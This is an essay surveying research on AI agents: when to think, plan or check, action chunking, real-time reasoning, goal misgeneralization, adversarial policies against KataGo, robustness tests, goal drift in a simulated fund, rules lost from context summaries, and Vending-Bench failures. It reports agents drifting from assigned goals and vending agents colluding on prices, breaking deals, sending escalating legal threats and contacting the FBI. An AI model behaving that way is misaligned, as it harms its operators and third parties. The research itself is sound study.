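An agent that can look at its surroundings again has to decide when to look, and how long to think before it acts. The standard rule comes from Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who in 1991 worked out a theory of *metareasoning*, or reasoning about how to reason. Their *value of computation* is the improvement that further thinking is expected to bring to the agent's choice, minus the cost of the thinking. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, a summary of part of their book, gives a version that amounts to

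V = U(α′) − U(α) − C(t)

Here α is the action that looks best now, α′ the one that will look best after thinking for a time t, U the value of an action and C the value lost by delaying. The agent can't know α′ beforehand, so it estimates the improvement. It performs the computation with the highest value, and when none has a positive value, it stops thinking and acts.

Thinking can be useless even when it takes almost no effort. If a shop needs between eight and ten cartons of milk and the dairy sells only crates of ten, working out the exact number won't change the order.

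The rule is hard to follow in practice. *Learning to select computations* (2017) treats the choice of what to compute as a separate decision process, in which the states are the agent's beliefs and every computation carries a penalty. Solving that process exactly is intractable, according to *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018), so practical methods often look only one computation ahead. They can stop too early if two computations together would change the decision but neither would alone. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the same rule to language models.

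### When the answer changes during the calculation

The formula assumes that choosing an action an hour later reduces its value only by a penalty for that hour. This assumption fails if conditions change in the meantime.

Suppose one of two wholesalers has milk left for tomorrow. Ordering from the right one is worth 100 to the shop, and from the wrong one 40. At five o'clock the agent is 70% sure it is the first, so ordering at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 40 = 82. If the agent spent an hour working through the stock lists it downloaded at five, it would know for certain which wholesaler had milk at five. If spending the hour reduces the payoff by 5 and nothing changes in the meantime, the value of the computation is 100 − 82 − 5 = 13, so the agent should think before ordering.

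But other shops are ordering too, so suppose there is a 40% chance that by six o'clock the wholesaler with milk has sold out and the other has received a delivery. The agent's conclusion about five o'clock is still correct, but an order based on it is now worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 40 = 76 on average. Ordering at five on a 70% guess would have been better, even if the hour had cost nothing. Thinking first is worse than guessing once the chance of a change exceeds 30% if the hour is free, or about 22% if it costs 5.

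If the wholesalers announce every change, the agent can avoid this loss by reading the announcements before it orders. It can then switch, and the order is worth 100 again.

### How often to plan

In many experiments on timing, this problem doesn't arise because the task pauses while the agent thinks. These experiments can still show whether thinking too often does harm. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.3-70B, an open language model from Meta, play Crafter, a two-dimensional game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. Over 100 games, an agent that never wrote a plan earned an average reward of 0.343. One that wrote a plan every four steps earned 0.379. One that planned before every action earned 0.349 and produced more than three times as many tokens as the agent that planned every four steps.

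The differences are small, but a second task gave a similar pattern and suggested a cause. The agent had to find its way through a network while seeing only the nearby part. Agents that planned at every step returned most often to the place they had been two steps before. Agents that never planned also backtracked a lot, presumably because they had no plan to keep to. Paglieri and colleagues conclude that frequent planning makes an agent change its plans too often, and they count this instability as a drawback of planning, alongside token use and delay. In the shop, an agent might order extra milk on Monday for a promotion and drop the promotion on Tuesday.

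The best planning frequency depended on the model and the task. A smaller Llama model did much worse in Crafter the more often it planned. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse in the network task when it planned often, perhaps because the task was easy enough to do without plans. It also did worse in Crafter when it planned at every step, partly because it confused the marker for a plan with markers it had learned for its own reasoning, so some of the apparent harm from planning was due to formatting.

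Telling a model to plan only when necessary did not work reliably, because models tended to plan either always or never. Paglieri and colleagues therefore trained a model with 8 billion parameters in two stages. It first imitated 1,024 games in which a 70-billion-parameter model had planned at intervals of two to twelve steps, and then practised by reinforcement learning. The trained agent scored 0.387, against 0.298 for an agent that went through the same two stages without plans. It also slightly beat the larger model's best score with 85% fewer tokens, though the comparison is uneven because the larger model had no training on the game. Without the first stage, the agent scored lower with plans (0.210) than without them (0.274).

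A language model judged the trained agent's plans and found that the agent completed 20% of them within 15 steps and had a good reason, such as the arrival of a monster, to replace another 41%. The agent neither finished the remaining plans, about 39%, in that time nor had a good reason to drop them. It had improved at deciding when to plan but was still far from following Russell and Wefald's rule.

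### Committing to several actions

An agent also has to choose how many actions to carry out before it looks again. Robots that use action chunking execute several actions before using new observations. This can stop errors from compounding when the robot's own corrections cause the harm, as in the proof by Simchowitz and colleagues.

Suppose a robot arm is slightly off its path, and the error would shrink by 20% per step if left alone. A badly learned correction makes the error grow by 10% instead, so after five corrections it is 61% larger. If the arm makes one such correction and then moves for four steps without another, the error shrinks to 1.1 × 0.8⁴, or about 45% of its original size. This benefit depends on the arm being stable without corrections. If uncorrected errors grew, they would keep growing throughout a long chunk.

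Chunking also makes an agent slower to react. If something changes at a random moment during a chunk of eight actions, the agent will take about four more on average before it notices.

Most systems use a fixed, hand-tuned chunk length. In *PACE*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to choose the length itself. Their example is Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back. An agent that commits to four moves at a time miscounts, and its third move pushes a box into a corner, where it is permanently stuck. Another agent solves the same puzzle by looking again after the one risky push and then making longer runs of safe moves.

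PACE uses a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters and two added components. One produces eight actions, and the other decides whether to execute the first one, two, four or all eight of them before looking again. Training has two stages:

1. The model learns to predict sequences of one, two, four and eight actions from successful solutions, without seeing what happens in between. The component that chooses the length does not train yet.
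2. Reinforcement learning then trains both components together. The agent may plan only a limited number of times per task, such as six in Sokoban, and earns no reward for success if it runs out.

Li and colleagues tested PACE in seven settings: two puzzles, household chores in ALFWorld with familiar and unfamiliar layouts, and short, medium and long science tasks in ScienceWorld, a text simulation. They compared PACE with the same trained model executing a fixed number of actions, and chose the best number for each setting after seeing the results.

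| Setting | Best fixed length | Success, fixed | Success, PACE | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding Puzzle | 3 | 45.3% | 60.9% | 15.6 |
| Sokoban | 8 | 32.8% | 35.9% | 3.1 |
| ALFWorld, familiar | 4 or 7 | 45.7% | 54.3% | 8.6 |
| ALFWorld, unfamiliar | 7 or 8 | 38.5% | 48.7% | 10.3 |
| ScienceWorld, short | 6 | 34.8% | 44.9% | 10.1 |
| ScienceWorld, medium | 5 or 7 | 58.2% | 69.1% | 10.9 |
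| ScienceWorld, long | 8 | 44.3% | 57.4% | 13.1 |

PACE also planned fewer times on average in every setting. In Sokoban it took an average of 30.1 moves per puzzle, 25.5% fewer than the 40.4 for the best fixed length. These averages include failed attempts, which can last up to 48 moves when the agent always makes eight at a time, so part of the difference may come from shorter failures.

The gain in success on Sokoban is weak evidence. All the reported percentages fit a test of 64 puzzles, which would mean the model solved 23 with PACE and 21 with the best fixed length. Before reinforcement learning, the same model solved 34.4% with its best fixed length, which would be 22 puzzles. The larger gains elsewhere are more convincing, though the fixed lengths were at a disadvantage there too, because the model had been trained with variable lengths. A model trained from the start to act in chunks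 of five might do better with that length.

On the medium science tasks, PACE executed all eight actions in 82.9% of its decisions, yet its success rate was 20 percentage points higher than when the same model always executed eight. The other 17% of decisions may account for the difference, although the experiment can't show which of them mattered. Li and colleagues also found that long chunks in the two puzzles stayed on an optimal path less often than they would have if errors were independent. The model's moves became less reliable the further ahead it had to predict the board without seeing it.

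As with planning, asking a model to choose its own chunk length gave mixed results. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, solved 57.8% of Sokoban puzzles when it chose the length and 43.8% with the best fixed length tested. On the short science tasks, choosing the length itself lowered its success rate from 58.2% to 46.3%.

### When a check would pay

A simple model gives a rough idea of how often an agent should stop to check. Suppose that it goes off course with probability e at each step, that every step off course is wasted, and that a check takes as long as c steps and always finds the problem. If the agent checks every n steps, the checks cost c/n per step. An error goes unnoticed for about half the interval, so wasted work costs about en/2 per step. The total is lowest when

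n = √(2c / e)

With an error rate of 1% and checks that take two steps, the best interval between checks is 20 steps. The checks and the wasted work then each add about 0.1 extra steps for every step of work. Checking after every step would add ten times as many extra steps in total. An agent that makes four times as many errors should check twice as often.

This model assumes that the agent can repair any problem it finds, but it can't undo pushing a box into a corner. An agent should therefore check before an irreversible action, however recently it last checked. Li and colleagues prove that if a run reaches a certain situation with probability ρ, and looking sooner there raises the chance of success by Δ, then changing the timing in that situation alone raises overall success by ρΔ. For example, if 30% of runs reach a dangerous push and an extra look raises success from there by 40 percentage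 points, the extra look raises overall success by 12 percentage points.

A check is also useless if the evidence needed to settle the question does not exist yet. *The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied this using decisions from real runs in software engineering and machine-learning research. A model sees the task, the record up to the decision and two possible directions, and must pick the one that turned out better. In one question, an agent is repairing a language model whose table of word representations has been corrupted. It can retrain the table or rescale it by various factors. Retraining brought the model's loss down to 7.4, while rescaling got it no lower than 10.1.

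Pan and colleagues found forks by comparing a successful and an unsuccessful attempt at the same task, or by looking within one run for a direction that the agent had tried, seen fail and replaced. A language model proposed 4,657 candidate forks from about 3,800 runs and rejected all but 1,809 under written rules. Four other models then tried to pick the better direction from the wording of the two options alone. Pan and colleagues dropped every fork that all four got right, which left 729. They kept the 502 for which all four models agreed on the better direction after reading the full record.

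Another model, GPT-5.5, sorted these questions by how much more an observer at the fork would need to see before the right choice was clearly justified. Pan and colleagues asked 14 models each question twice, reversing the order of the options the second time. They counted a question as correct only if both answers were right, so guessing would score 25%.

| Evidence needed to settle the choice | Questions | Average accuracy |
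|---|---|---|
| A decisive fact already in the record | 158 | 62.3% |
| Hints in the record, taken together | 219 | 42.9% |
| The next observation | 56 | 31.5% |
| A completed test or more work | 69 | 21.0% |

About three quarters of the questions required no further observation, yet models still often chose wrongly. Reasoning for longer did not help. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, accuracy changed by −0.2 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model, and by 2.2 for the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, both within the range of chance. Both models reasoned longest about the last group of questions, on which they did worst. By Russell and Wefald's rule, most of that reasoning had negative net value, because it used computation and rarely improved the choice.

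A single look would have been enough to answer the 56 questions in the third group. The test did not allow one, but an agent at work could often run a command or open a file before choosing. These questions make up about one in nine of the forks, but that share can't serve as an estimate for ordinary work because the selection removed easy questions and favoured forks where an agent had gone wrong. GPT-5.5 also had the right answers when it sorted the questions, which may have made some evidence seem more decisive than it would have at the time.

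On 41 programming tasks, a fixed agent's success rate rose from 14.6% to 39.0% when its instructions included the right choice at each known fork. This advice came from earlier runs on the same tasks, so the agent had hindsight it could not have gained by pausing.

### When the world does not wait

In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) built three games that move on after a fixed number of tokens, whether or not the agent has finished thinking. In one, the agent crosses a road with traffic. In another, it steers a snake towards apples that soon disappear, and in the third, it cooks with a partner who doesn't wait. If the agent has no action ready, the snake keeps going in the same direction and the cook stands still.

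A planning agent that could think across several game steps earned 0.92 of the best score when each step lasted 32,000 tokens, but only 0.05 when each lasted 4,000. A reactive agent always answered in time, but its score fell from 0.89 in easy games to 0.15 in hard ones. In one game of Snake, the reactive agent went for the nearest apple and trapped itself. The planning agent recognized the trap, but it was still reasoning about where the snake had been two steps earlier.

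Wen and colleagues then ran both kinds of agent at once and let the reactive one read the planner's unfinished reasoning. This combination scored 0.58 at the highest speed and 0.50 in the hardest games. Cutting off a planner's reasoning at the deadline worked much less well, because unfinished reasoning usually contains no action.

The combination still uses a preset division between fast and slow thinking. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to decide when to stop thinking in games that advanced every 50 to 400 tokens. They distinguished failures caused by action, such as stepping in front of a car, from failures caused by inaction, such as being hit while thinking.

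At the highest speed on an unfamiliar version of the road-crossing game *Frogger*, a model trained in an environment that paused while it thought lost every game through inaction. A model trained to answer within a fixed limit lost 75.8% of its games through wrong moves and none through inaction. The model that had learned its own timing won 69.3% of its games, lost 19.0% through inaction and lost 11.7% through wrong moves.

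Part of the improvement came from the remedy in the wholesaler example. Schneider and colleagues added each new view of the game to the model's context while it was still reasoning, so that it could revise its decision before acting. On practised versions of Snake, this raised the score from 0.56 to 0.94 when the game moved every 200 tokens, but only from 0.55 to 0.60 when it moved every 50, which left too little time to reason about the new information. Training the model on a slow game and gradually speeding it up then raised the score at the highest speed to 0.85.

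In these experiments, slowing down helped when the environment didn't change while the agent thought and the extra thought could change its decision. Otherwise, the effect of slowing down depends on what happens during the pause, so the results don't support it as a general form of caution. The snake keeps moving, the frog stays in the path of the next car, and a driverless car that stops to wait may still be blocking the road. The shop's agent can safely think overnight about a new brand of soup, but if it is still thinking about the milk order when the dairy stops taking orders, the delay has the same effect as deciding not to order any.

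The evidence for learned timing comes from small models in simple games. The training used by Schneider and colleagues also requires control over how fast the world moves. An agent that runs a shop would have to learn in a simulation, because nobody can slow down the shop's suppliers while it practises, and its timing would be only as good as the simulation's estimate of how quickly stock runs out.

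## Experiments that change the conditions on purpose

In most of these games the surroundings kept changing, but they followed rules the agents had trained on. Other researchers take a trained agent and deliberately change its conditions, such as the layout of the world, the opponent, the wording of a request or the pressure on the agent to give up its goal. Because they know what they changed, they can usually tell what caused a drop in performance.

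### A coin in a new place

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Software generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few of them, but the coin is always at the right end. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on these levels, rewarding them only for reaching the coin, and then put the coin in random places. The agents still got past the obstacles and enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

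In unfamiliar conditions, an agent can keep its skills but use them to pursue the wrong target, a failure called *goal misgeneralization*. Writers on AI safety had discussed this possibility since at least 2016, but Langosco and colleagues were the first to demonstrate it in trained agents. Earlier work on unfamiliar conditions had mostly dealt with agents that stopped doing anything sensible. Goal misgeneralization may be more dangerous, since a competent agent can do more harm than one that no longer acts sensibly.

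The reward was correct, but in training, going for the coin and going right earned the same reward, so nothing in the agents' experience favoured going for the coin. Richens and Everitt's theorem about causal models suggests that more levels of the same kind would not have helped.

Langosco and colleagues separate the two failures formally by testing whether a run is better explained by a policy pursuing some goal or by a device with a fixed response to each situation. If the reward is low and the goal explanation fits better, the agent has misgeneralized its goal. In a small grid world, the probability of being goal-directed was 99.99% for a policy that walked to where the goal used to be and about 7% for one that got stuck when its starting point moved. The calculation must cover every goal the policy might have, so it is feasible only in very small worlds.

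It is harder to say what the CoinRun agents were pursuing. They might have learned to go right or to go to the wall at the end, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases, and each time it passed through and kept going right. But the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, so it had learned a different substitute for the coin than the part that chooses actions.

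Agents can also learn a substitute goal that matches the reward only loosely in training. In another game, agents earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though half of the keys were useless.

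An agent's score can look like partial success even when the agent reaches the goal only by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59% of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.5%, because an agent can run into the coin on its way to the end. The standard agent's slightly higher score may come only from avoiding monsters and lava better.

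When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels, the agents pursued it far more often in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of each training level was enough for agents to find them anywhere in a level. In a maze game, agents trained to find cheese near the top right corner kept treating the corner as the target until the area where the cheese could appear was quite large. In both games, the researchers had to know which feature to vary. CoinRun's original levels already differed in many ways, but not in the coin's position.

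### An opponent that looks for weaknesses

Langosco and colleagues chose by hand what to change, whereas Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained one agent to find conditions in which another fails. They attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then explores possible continuations. The attacking agent, or adversary, could use KataGo's network during training and in its own search, but in the games it could act only by making ordinary moves.

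The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. A fixed rule against early passing stopped this attack. The second adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game, and often fell only one move before it lost the ring. This adversary was not good at Go in general, and human amateurs could beat it.

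More search helped KataGo, but not much:

| Positions searched per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 positions per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Searching ten million positions takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. About 2,400 times as much computation reduced KataGo's losses by only about a quarter. This is probably because the search relies on the network to judge the positions it reaches, and the network misjudges rings. Extra search would then help mainly when it looks far enough ahead to reach the capture itself. This resembles the bias that remained when Hägele and colleagues averaged many answers from the same model.

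KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of the program's training games from positions with such rings. This made KataGo harder to beat but did not remove the weakness. The old adversary lost all 50 games against a retrained version that searched only 32 positions per move. After further training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same version at 4,096 positions per move, and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000.

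Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first continued the developer's training for more than twice as long. One new adversary beat the resulting program in 91% of games when it searched 512 positions per move, using a different trick in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones. Another used a larger ring to beat a still later version in 56% of games when that version searched 65,536 positions per move.

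The second defence had nine rounds. In each round, the defender trained against the latest adversary, and then a new adversary trained against the defender. The defender quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against each adversary it had trained with. But the last adversary won 42% of games against the final defender when the defender searched 65,536 positions per move. A separately trained adversary won 81% when the defender searched 512, although that adversary had used less than 5% as much computation as the defender.

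For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, but it also lost to ring attacks. They now suspect that the weakness comes from training a program by having it play against itself, because an opponent with the same blind spot never exploits it.

People see little difference between the rings, and a novice can easily learn to defend against them. The retrained programs seem to have learned to handle particular rings rather than rings in general. This is discouraging for other agents, because Go has fixed rules and a narrow range of possible attacks, and KataGo was already far better than any human.

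### Reworded requests, renamed fields and failing tools

Language-model agents often meet much milder changes, such as a customer who types carelessly or a tool that times out. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested how well 15 models cope with these. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the models between early 2024 and mid-2026. The researchers used two existing benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, calculation or reading files. In τ-bench, the agent handles bookings and refunds for a simulated airline. They kept 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the others contained errors.

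They ran each task five times under normal conditions and then changed the conditions in three ways:

- **Wording.** GPT-4o wrote five versions of each request with the same meaning but with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. A question about the French capital became "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?"
- **Formats.** The software renamed data fields and rearranged the tools' responses, so that a departure time of 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM.
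- **Faults.** Each call to a tool had a 20% chance of triggering a fault, most often a timeout, a server error or a refusal because of too many requests.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives updated results for each agent. Averaging them over all 15 agents shows how much of its normal accuracy an agent typically kept:

| Change | Average share of accuracy kept | Lowest share |
|---|---|---|
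| Faults | 97% | 81% |
| Formats | 95% | 82% |
| Wording | 86% | 76% |

Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents handle technical failures better than rewording. This may be partly because few of the failures reached the agents. In the published pseudocode, the software retries a failed call up to three times before returning an error to the agent, and the retries succeed 30%, 50% and 70% of the time. Since 20% of calls fail at first, the agent receives an error on about 2% of its calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). It would receive no errors in about two-thirds of runs with twenty calls.

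The averages for formats and wording also overstate the losses a little. A chance fall in accuracy lowers the score but a chance rise doesn't raise it, so even a perfectly robust agent would tend to score slightly below 100%. Some losses were too large for this to explain. One of the 12 agents listed in Princeton's *Robustness on GAIA* kept only 60% of its accuracy after rewording, dropping from 34.7% to about 21%.

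Three of the study's twelve measures cover robustness to these three changes. Four cover consistency, meaning whether repeated runs have the same outcome, involve the same kinds of action, follow the same order and use similar resources. Three cover predictability, or how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results. The last two cover how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm this does. The overall reliability score averages the scores for consistency, predictability and robustness. It leaves out the rule-breaking measures because an average could hide a rare disaster.

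Rabanser and colleagues conclude that agents became much more accurate over two years but only slightly more reliable. Across the 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, and reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the least accurate agent already scored 0.92 for robustness, which left little room to improve. About three quarters of the gap between the lowest and highest reliability scores comes from predictability, which partly reflects accuracy. An agent that always claimed to be certain would get a predictability score equal to its accuracy.

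Consistency is better evidence for their conclusion. The agent with the highest reliability score got 0.83 for consistency of outcome. With five runs per task, an agent would score about that if four fifths of its tasks always turned out the same way and the rest succeeded half the time at random. The least accurate agent got 0.80, partly because failing the same task every time counts as consistent.

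Princeton also corrected two problems in the original study. The consistency formula had scored any task with mixed results as zero, and agents could look up some of GAIA's answers online. After the corrections, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts an agent in game-like environments without instructions, which is a much bigger change than rewording a familiar request. The agent has to act to find out what the rules are and how to win. When the test launched in March 2026, the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* reported that humans could solve every environment, while leading models scored under 1%.

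Newer models have since scored far higher, but the models alone may not account for the gain. Chen and colleagues conclude from their survey that the harness, rather than the model, often limits how long a task an agent can complete. An agent's score on unfamiliar tasks therefore measures the model and harness together, and two models' scores can be compared only if the models were tested in comparable setups.

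Suppose a model scores 60% with a test's standard setup and 90% with one adapted to the model. Which score better measures how well the model copes with novelty depends on what the adaptation did. The 60% understates what the model can do if the adaptation only let it work as its developers intended. But if engineers also used what they had learned about this kind of game, people did some of the adapting in advance, and the 90% overstates how well the agent would do in a new kind of game.

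A test of novelty also becomes less novel with time. The format of ARC-AGI-3 was new to the models in March 2026, but developers have since been able to prepare for it.

### Pressure on the goal

An agent can understand its surroundings and still drift from its instructions. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues had four language models from 2024 manage a simulated investment fund. They instructed each agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Every simulated quarter, the agent received accurate data, plus news and emails that favoured the other goal but never ordered it to change. The drift score compares the agent's investments with those it made without this pressure. For example, an agent would score 0.2 if the share of its budget in suitable stocks fell from 80% to 60% under pressure.

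When the goal was stated plainly, agents told to maximise profits had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93, compared with 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions. Telling agents that this was their "one and only goal" greatly reduced drift in both cases.

That wording was not enough when the agent had to pursue profit for a while before returning to cutting emissions. Agents drifted more the longer the first phase lasted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought the right stocks after 64 quarters, when its context held more than 90,000 tokens. Agents failed to sell their old stocks more often than they bought the wrong new ones.

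Arike and colleagues then tested why a longer first phase does harm. When they replaced that phase with a single repeated token, which kept the instructions just as far back in the context, most of the drift disappeared. When they replaced the agent's past responses with meaningless sentences, drift grew with the number of sentences. This suggests that agents continue the pattern of their own past behaviour, as in self-conditioning, though most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

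In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the others showed almost no drift over 30 quarters of pressure. The researchers then had each model take over a fund after GPT-4o mini had managed it for 30 quarters and drifted from the assigned goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted further. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In the version where the goal switched after 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 did.

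Many of the models that failed had identified the right goal and put new money into the right stocks, but they kept the wrong ones they already held. Part of the problem was unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini followed the goal perfectly only when its instructions explicitly stated that the budget included stocks the fund already owned. If the owner told the agent running the grocery shop to stop stocking alcohol, it could make a similar mistake by ordering no more but leaving the remaining bottles on the shelf.

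An agent should drop an old goal when the goal has really changed. Menon, Saebo and colleagues also rewrote an agent's instructions after 15 quarters, replacing profit with low emissions, without announcing the change in a new message. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the version of Sonnet that reasons before answering usually switched. An agent that resists every change in its behaviour would do well in the first experiment but badly in this one.

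It is uncertain how far these results apply elsewhere. The 2026 experiments used only ten runs per condition in the fund simulation. Taking over from a weaker agent had different effects in a second simulation, where agents decided the order in which a hospital should treat emergency patients.

### Rules lost in a summary

In the fund, the agent's instructions stayed in its context throughout. In a very long run they may not, because many harnesses summarise older text to make room for new text. *Governance Decay* (2026) finds that this can silently remove rules the agent must follow. General prohibitions, which safety tests usually cover, tend to survive. Rules specific to one workplace are most at risk, such as a shop owner's instruction never to order more than forty cartons of milk without asking her.

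A stronger model helps only if it also writes summaries that keep the rules. Even then, an attacker can place text in the context that causes the summary to omit a rule, or the harness may discard the oldest text. The remedy, which the paper calls *constraint pinning*, is to store the rules separately and not summarise them. This works only for rules stated in words the harness can quote, and it fails if an attacker's message convincingly impersonates the agent's operator.

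Pinning the instructions would not have stopped the drift in the investment fund, because the agents there could still read them. So a shop owner who finds sixty cartons in the back room would need to check whether her rule was still in the agent's context when it placed the order.

### Imposed and natural shifts

All these experiments measure how a change affects an agent, but not how often the change occurs in ordinary use. A change that ruins 90% of runs but happens once in 10,000 spoils only about one run in 11,000. Careless wording reduces the average agent's successes in the Princeton study by about one in seven, and customers often write carelessly. Ranking weaknesses by the size of their effect in an experiment can therefore put them in the wrong order.

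How often a shift occurs can also change once people know about it. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since its release in 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier player who had exploited the ring. Their adversary found it with about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The team's Go expert then learned the trick from the adversary's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. Other players have since used it against several Go programs.

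Experimenters also tend to change one thing at a time and keep the right answer the same. In the Princeton study, the flight still left at two o'clock after the software renamed the field. When a dairy changes owners, its order form, delivery day and reliability may all change in the same month, and the old order may no longer be right. An agent that handles each change well separately may not handle them together, because it can mistake the effects of one for those of another.

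Some shifts happen without an experimenter causing them. Agents running a simulated vending machine have gone badly off course through their own misunderstandings, which no list of planned changes would include. Conditions can also change slowly after a test ends, as companies move databases and update their tools. Rabanser and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the same tests at intervals while an agent is in use, to detect a gradual decline even if nobody predicted its cause.

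## Records of long runs and how they fail

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) has an agent run a simulated vending business in which each step is easy and only the length of the run makes the task hard. The agent starts with $500 and a machine that costs $2 a day to operate. It finds wholesalers with a search engine, orders goods by email, sets prices and collects the cash. A second agent does the physical work, such as moving goods from storage into the machine. A language model writes the wholesalers' replies, and sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages but ends early if the agent can't pay the daily fee for ten days in a row.

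Most runs used about 25 million tokens. Nearly all were repeats, because the harness showed the model up to 30,000 tokens of its recent history at every step. The agent could also save notes and look them up later.

Backlund and Petersson ran each of nine models five times and scored them by net worth, meaning cash plus unsold stock. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218. A person who did the task once, for five hours and without preparation, reached $844. In its best run, Sonnet tracked the daily sales of each product and worked out that it sold more at weekends. But every model had runs that went badly wrong. Sonnet made a profit in only three of its five runs, and in one it sold nothing.

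### One late delivery

Most of these failures began with a wholesaler's email that gave an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, the agent told its helper to restock the machine. The goods sometimes arrived later in the day, and when they did, the helper reported an error. Waiting a few hours and checking the stock again would have solved the problem.

In its shortest run, Sonnet instead concluded that the business had failed and announced that it was closing. When the $2 fee continued, it wrote to the FBI to report a cybercrime. When later reminded to continue, it insisted that the business no longer existed. After a similar mistake, o3-mini typed its tool commands as ordinary text, which had no effect, for about 1,300 messages. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, before the goods came, and then sent the supplier daily legal threats with deadlines that shrank from 30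 days to one second.

In each case, the first mistake was a small error of inference. The agents then acted on it for hundreds of messages while their context filled with their own accounts of the disaster. This resembles self-conditioning, but the experiment did not separate the effect of those accounts from the effect of the original mistake.

Agents rarely recovered, but one did after just rereading an email. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared at message 245 that its business had failed, and did nothing useful for more than 700 messages. Then it reread an email it had already seen and noticed that it was dated after its failed attempt to restock. It restocked the machine and made some sales.

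A full context does not explain the failures well. On average, Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its history first reached the 30,000-token limit, while Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before reaching it. Across the nine models, the correlation between the two dates was only 0.17. With nine data points, the true correlation could be anywhere from moderately negative to strongly positive, so this is weak evidence by itself. A test with GPT-4o mini adds some evidence, since the agent did worse with a limit of 60,000 tokens than with one of 10,000. Removing the daily fee did not raise its sales either, because without the fee it tended to keep waiting for the next day.

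These scores are now out of date. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a successor in which the business runs for a full simulated year, some suppliers are dishonest and deliveries can fail. The score is the final balance, averaged over five runs. Futurism reports an average of just over $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6 and just under $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro, again from a starting balance of $500. Andon Labs, which created both versions, has estimated that a good strategy would earn about $63,000.

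Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, in a contest between agents running neighbouring vending machines, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). This figure is hard to compare with the others because the agents were competing. They could email one another and began to coordinate prices, but GPT-5.6 Sol soon sold below the minimum price it had proposed. Newer agents evidently keep a business going for much longer than those of early 2025, but we can't tell from a final balance whether they run it as an owner would want. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer test with vending machines at several sites, also notes that final results reveal little about why agents succeed or fail.

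### Damage that accumulates quietly

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) studied errors that a busy user could easily miss. They gave 19 models documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation, and had them make a long series of edits.

The researchers used edits that can be undone, so that they could measure the damage without a correct answer for every edit. For example, a model splits a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would restore the original. Software then compares the content of the two versions, using different rules for each field. In a recipe, changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score considerably, but rewriting 200 grams as 0.2 kilograms does not affect it. A full run has ten round trips, or 20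 edits.

The model made each edit in a new session. It saw the current document but no record of earlier edits, so an error could carry over only through the document itself.

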